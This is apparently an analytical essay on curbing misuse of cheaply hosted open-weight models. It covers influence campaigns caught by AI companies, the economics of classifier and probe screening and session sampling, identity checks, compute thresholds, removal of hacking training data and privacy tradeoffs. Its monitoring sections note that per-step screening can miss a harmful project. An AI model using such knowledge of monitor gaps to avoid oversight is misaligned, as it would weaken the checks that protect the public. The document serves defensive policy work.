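Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to one account run by a French advertising agency, which had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms and took opposing political positions. Seeing all of the operation's traffic in one place helped, because someone who saw only a few of the requests might have taken them for ordinary rewriting.

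Anthropic can often see an influence operation before the public does, because people use Claude to plan campaigns and write the material. It can't see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on outside researchers to find out. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who had alternatives to ChatGPT. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's messages also described a wider influence effort that ran DeepSeek and Qwen models locally.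 The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but OpenAI learned about it and banned the account. The posts OpenAI found had almost no audience.

OpenAI had seen a similar mix of tools earlier. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted an actor Anthropic had flagged. Shared reports can connect such cases when each company has seen only part of the activity.

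Some supposedly independent criminal services still depend on monitored models; Google found that one, Xanthorox, relied on commercial APIs. Investigators can also start from the attack instead of the prompts, which works whatever model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations of break-ins as well as on use of Google's Gemini models. In May 2026, Google reported attack code that exploited a previously unknown flaw and that it believed someone had developed with AI, the first such code it had found. The discovery may have prevented a large attack.

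All these reports come from companies describing their own successes, and Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases. The reports can't show how much misuse the companies missed or how much took place on open models. Anthropic found only one case involving its strongest models, an attempt to copy their abilities. That could mean the extra safeguards on those models work, that misuse went unnoticed, or both.

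### What screening costs

Suppose a host pays $0.10 per million tokens to run a classifier, the same as OpenAI's input price for GPT-6 Luna. Screening adds 5% to the cost of input priced at $2 per million tokens, and two-thirds to the cost of input priced at $0.15. If the classifier also rereads cached context, which the customer buys at $0.003 per million tokens, screening that context costs 33 times what the customer pays for it.

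The table applies this to the agent session from the section on prices. That session uses 10 million cached tokens, 200,000 fresh tokens and 50,000 output tokens, and it costs $0.09 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at off-peak rates and $7.25 on Claude Opus 5.

| What the classifier reads | Screening cost | Relative to V4.1-Flash session | Relative to Opus 5 session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entire context at every step | $1.03 | 1,140% | 14% |
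| New tokens only | $0.025 | 28% | 0.3% |
| New tokens and a 1,000-token summary at each of 84 steps | $0.033 | 37% | 0.5% |
| New tokens, with a classifier at $0.01 per million | $0.0025 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| New tokens in a tenth of sessions | $0.0025 on average | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Screening only new tokens removes almost all the cost, since the classifier has already processed the rest. But a harmful project can look harmless when each step is screened separately. Giving the classifier a short summary of the session restores some context for less than a cent, excluding the cost of writing the summary. The classifier could also keep its own KV cache. If cached tokens cost one-fiftieth as much as new input, as they do for DeepSeek's customers, it could consider the whole session for about $0.045. The attention designs that make agents cheap to run can therefore also make them cheaper to monitor.

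Sampling catches repeated misuse much more reliably than a single attempt. If a host screens a tenth of sessions and the classifier never misses, it catches someone with one harmful session 10% of the time and someone with 30 harmful sessions 96% of the time. For long sessions, sampling individual steps works better. If 20 steps of a session are recognizably harmful, checking a tenth of all steps at random finds at least one of them 88% of the time.

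A host can also run a cheap classifier on everything and a better one on whatever looks suspicious. If the $0.01 classifier sends 5% of new tokens to the $0.10 one, screening the example session costs $0.00375, or about 4% of the session's price on V4.1-Flash.

The classifiers that need the least computation are probes, which use numbers that the main model has already computed. A simple probe on a vector of 7,000 numbers takes about 14,000 operations per token, while V4.1-Flash needs about 32 billion to generate one. Only the host can run a probe, because a router has no access to the model's internal state. But all hosts of an open-weight model run nearly the same network, so a developer could train one probe and publish it for all of them to use. Serving programs would have to support it, and hosts would have to choose to turn it on.

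The cost of human review is harder to reduce. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions. Out of a million sessions, it flags 95 malicious ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. At $5 per review, checking them all costs about $5,500 in staff time. That is 6% of the cost of running the sessions on V4.1-Flash and 0.08% of the cost on Opus 5.

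Well-designed screening therefore seems affordable even at V4.1-Flash's prices. Hosts might still avoid it because some compete over very small price differences. StreamLake, for example, undercuts DeepSeek by only 4%.

### Customer checks by hosts

Unlike screening, an identity check doesn't have to be repeated for every token. If a check cost $2, it would cost as much as 22 of the example sessions on V4.1-Flash. That is less than 1% of the first month's bill for a team that runs 3,000 sessions a month, but four times the bill for someone who wants to spend 50 cents trying out a model. Hosts could let small customers in without a check and require one above a certain level of spending. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each in computing, so a threshold of a few hundred dollars would trigger a check for similar work.

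When dozens of hosts sell the same model, however, a check at one host mostly moves determined attackers to another. Checks also fail when attackers use someone else's account. The activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, and a criminal group used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks while attacking other victims.

Rules that apply to every host in a large market would make checks harder to avoid, although hosts abroad could still sell to anyone. Verifying an account's owner also helps when a thief uses the account, because the host can warn the owner and investigators have a place to start. Developers could also require checks through their licenses. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the model's weights under a restrictive license, so open-weight developers can attach conditions. The MIT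 license of V4.1-Flash has no such conditions, and a license deters only people who expect it to be enforced.

### Reports from cloud providers

Customers who rent a server to run the model themselves bypass the hosts, but the cloud provider still knows who is paying. Governments could require cloud providers to verify customers and report suspicious use. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers and reports on their large training runs.

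Such reports work better for training than for serving. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so it stands out. At $16 an hour, $1,000 rents an eight-GPU server for less than three days, and many ordinary businesses rent the same server for much longer. A threshold low enough to cover one attack would produce reports on almost every customer. More efficient models will make this worse because the same attack will need less computing.

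Providers could keep good records of who rented which machine and when, instead of trying to recognize attacks as they happen. If investigators traced an attack to a server, they could ask for the renter's identity. According to Anthropic, US agencies can already ask a company to preserve data for 90 days while they seek permission to see it. This approach doesn't help when the attacker owns the hardware.

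### Training-compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act relies on duties for developers rather than monitoring of users. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. The table shows how much text three open-weight models would each need to reach the threshold.

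| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion |

For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures are only a guide because reinforcement learning adds to the total, but V4.1-Flash could easily be below the threshold, and GLM-5.3, the model that built the Firefox attacks, might be too.

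A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns training compute into capability 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. With an improvement of that size, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train would take 8 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold.

The European Commission can respond by changing the threshold or by designating particular models below it. Cheap serving doesn't weaken a training threshold much, because the legal threshold is based on the computing used to train a model, not the cost of running it. The duties also apply before release, when one company still controls the model and can change what every later host will serve.

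### Removing hazardous training data

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the model wouldn't advance what freely available models could do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI will make hacking worse.

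Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. This is probably because finding and exploiting flaws draws on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to improve. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Removing data may work better for dangers that depend on particular facts than for a broad skill like hacking. People with the weights can also train the model further, and anyone who wanted a stronger hacking model could already download V4.1-Flash.

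Even so, this method suits cheap serving because it adds nothing to the cost of a token and affects every copy, including those on private hardware. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also affects every copy, but may not be reliable. US and UK government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

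K3 was nonetheless much weaker than the best closed models. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop attacks. In 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The testers had turned off the extra safeguards that the US models have in normal use. An open model may run without similar safeguards, because each host decides which ones to add.

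### Restricted release while defenders prepare

A developer can also give a new model to trusted defenders first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview about five months before an open-weight model reached similar ability.

The head start lasts only until another developer releases a comparable model openly, and no company can control when that happens. Cheap serving makes it end more abruptly, since almost anyone can soon use the new model at a low price. Five months is also short for organizations that update their systems slowly, such as hospitals. But a temporary restriction can still have a lasting benefit, because flaws that defenders fix during that time stay fixed.

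Someone also has to decide who counts as a trusted defender. In June 2026, the Trump administration declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for all non-US users, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). A restriction by nationality excludes foreign hospitals, banks and software developers along with foreign attackers. Attacks on these defenders can spread, and much of the software they maintain is also used in the United States.

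### Whom current rules cover

The AI Act applies to developers that offer models in the EU, including foreign ones. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of its documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. A host that serves the weights unchanged generally doesn't take on the developer's duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is also aimed at developers. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

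The White House accord of September 2026 covers fewer companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the deal as "police yourselves". The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

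DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, which make many of the leading open-weight models, did not sign, and neither did independent hosts such as DeepInfra and Fireworks. Meta signed, but audits of Meta won't show how people use its open-weight Muse Spark Open on other hosts. None of these laws or reported commitments specifically requires an independent host to screen prompts sent to an open-weight model.

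Mozilla reports that the United States also debated banning open weights in the weeks before September 2026 and decided against it. Relations with Chinese developers were tense at the time. The White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused the company of training K3 on outputs from Claude Fable.

Supporters of restrictions can point out that nobody can recall weights after release. The UK's AI Security Institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But most popular open models come from China. A US ban could stop American companies from releasing or hosting open models, but it couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded or close hosts abroad. American users might then lose the hosts whose practices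 US authorities can most easily influence.

### Privacy and concentration of power

An agent's context can include a company's source code, patients' records or a lawyer's correspondence. Wider monitoring means more companies read such material, and keeping it longer gives thieves more to steal. Automatic redaction reduces these risks only partly. DigitalOcean removes names, passwords and other sensitive details from the records it shows customers of an optional logging service, but warns that its system may miss some.

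Governments can also demand the data that companies store. Anthropic received between 0 and 99 US national security orders in 2024, the narrowest range it reported. Other governments may face fewer limits on such demands. The operation that OpenAI uncovered in China targeted dissidents around the world, and an agency that runs such operations could use hosts' logs to find more dissidents. The only safe model for them may be one that runs on private hardware.

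Classifiers also make mistakes. The 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed within six months had temporarily cut off people or businesses. If hosts shared lists of banned customers, one company's mistake could shut someone out of many services.

Monitoring rules could also give a few companies more power over who may use AI. In the earlier example, screening new tokens costs 28% of the price of a V4.1-Flash session but only 0.3% of the price of an Opus 5 session. A badly designed rule would thus hurt cheap hosts much more than sellers of expensive closed models, and might put some of those hosts out of business. This matters because one government's decision can cut off users of closed models, as the June ban did when Anthropic's foreign users lost access to its best models, whereas no government can withdraw weights that people already have.

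Screening can be less intrusive than critics assume. A host can run a classifier while the text is in memory, keep only flagged passages, and delete those after a fixed time unless a person confirms a problem. It can also limit closer checks to areas such as hacking, and publish its error rates. These measures would reduce the risk from stored data, but customers would still have to trust that the host looks only for what it has announced. Governments could widen the list of forbidden subjects once the system is in place.
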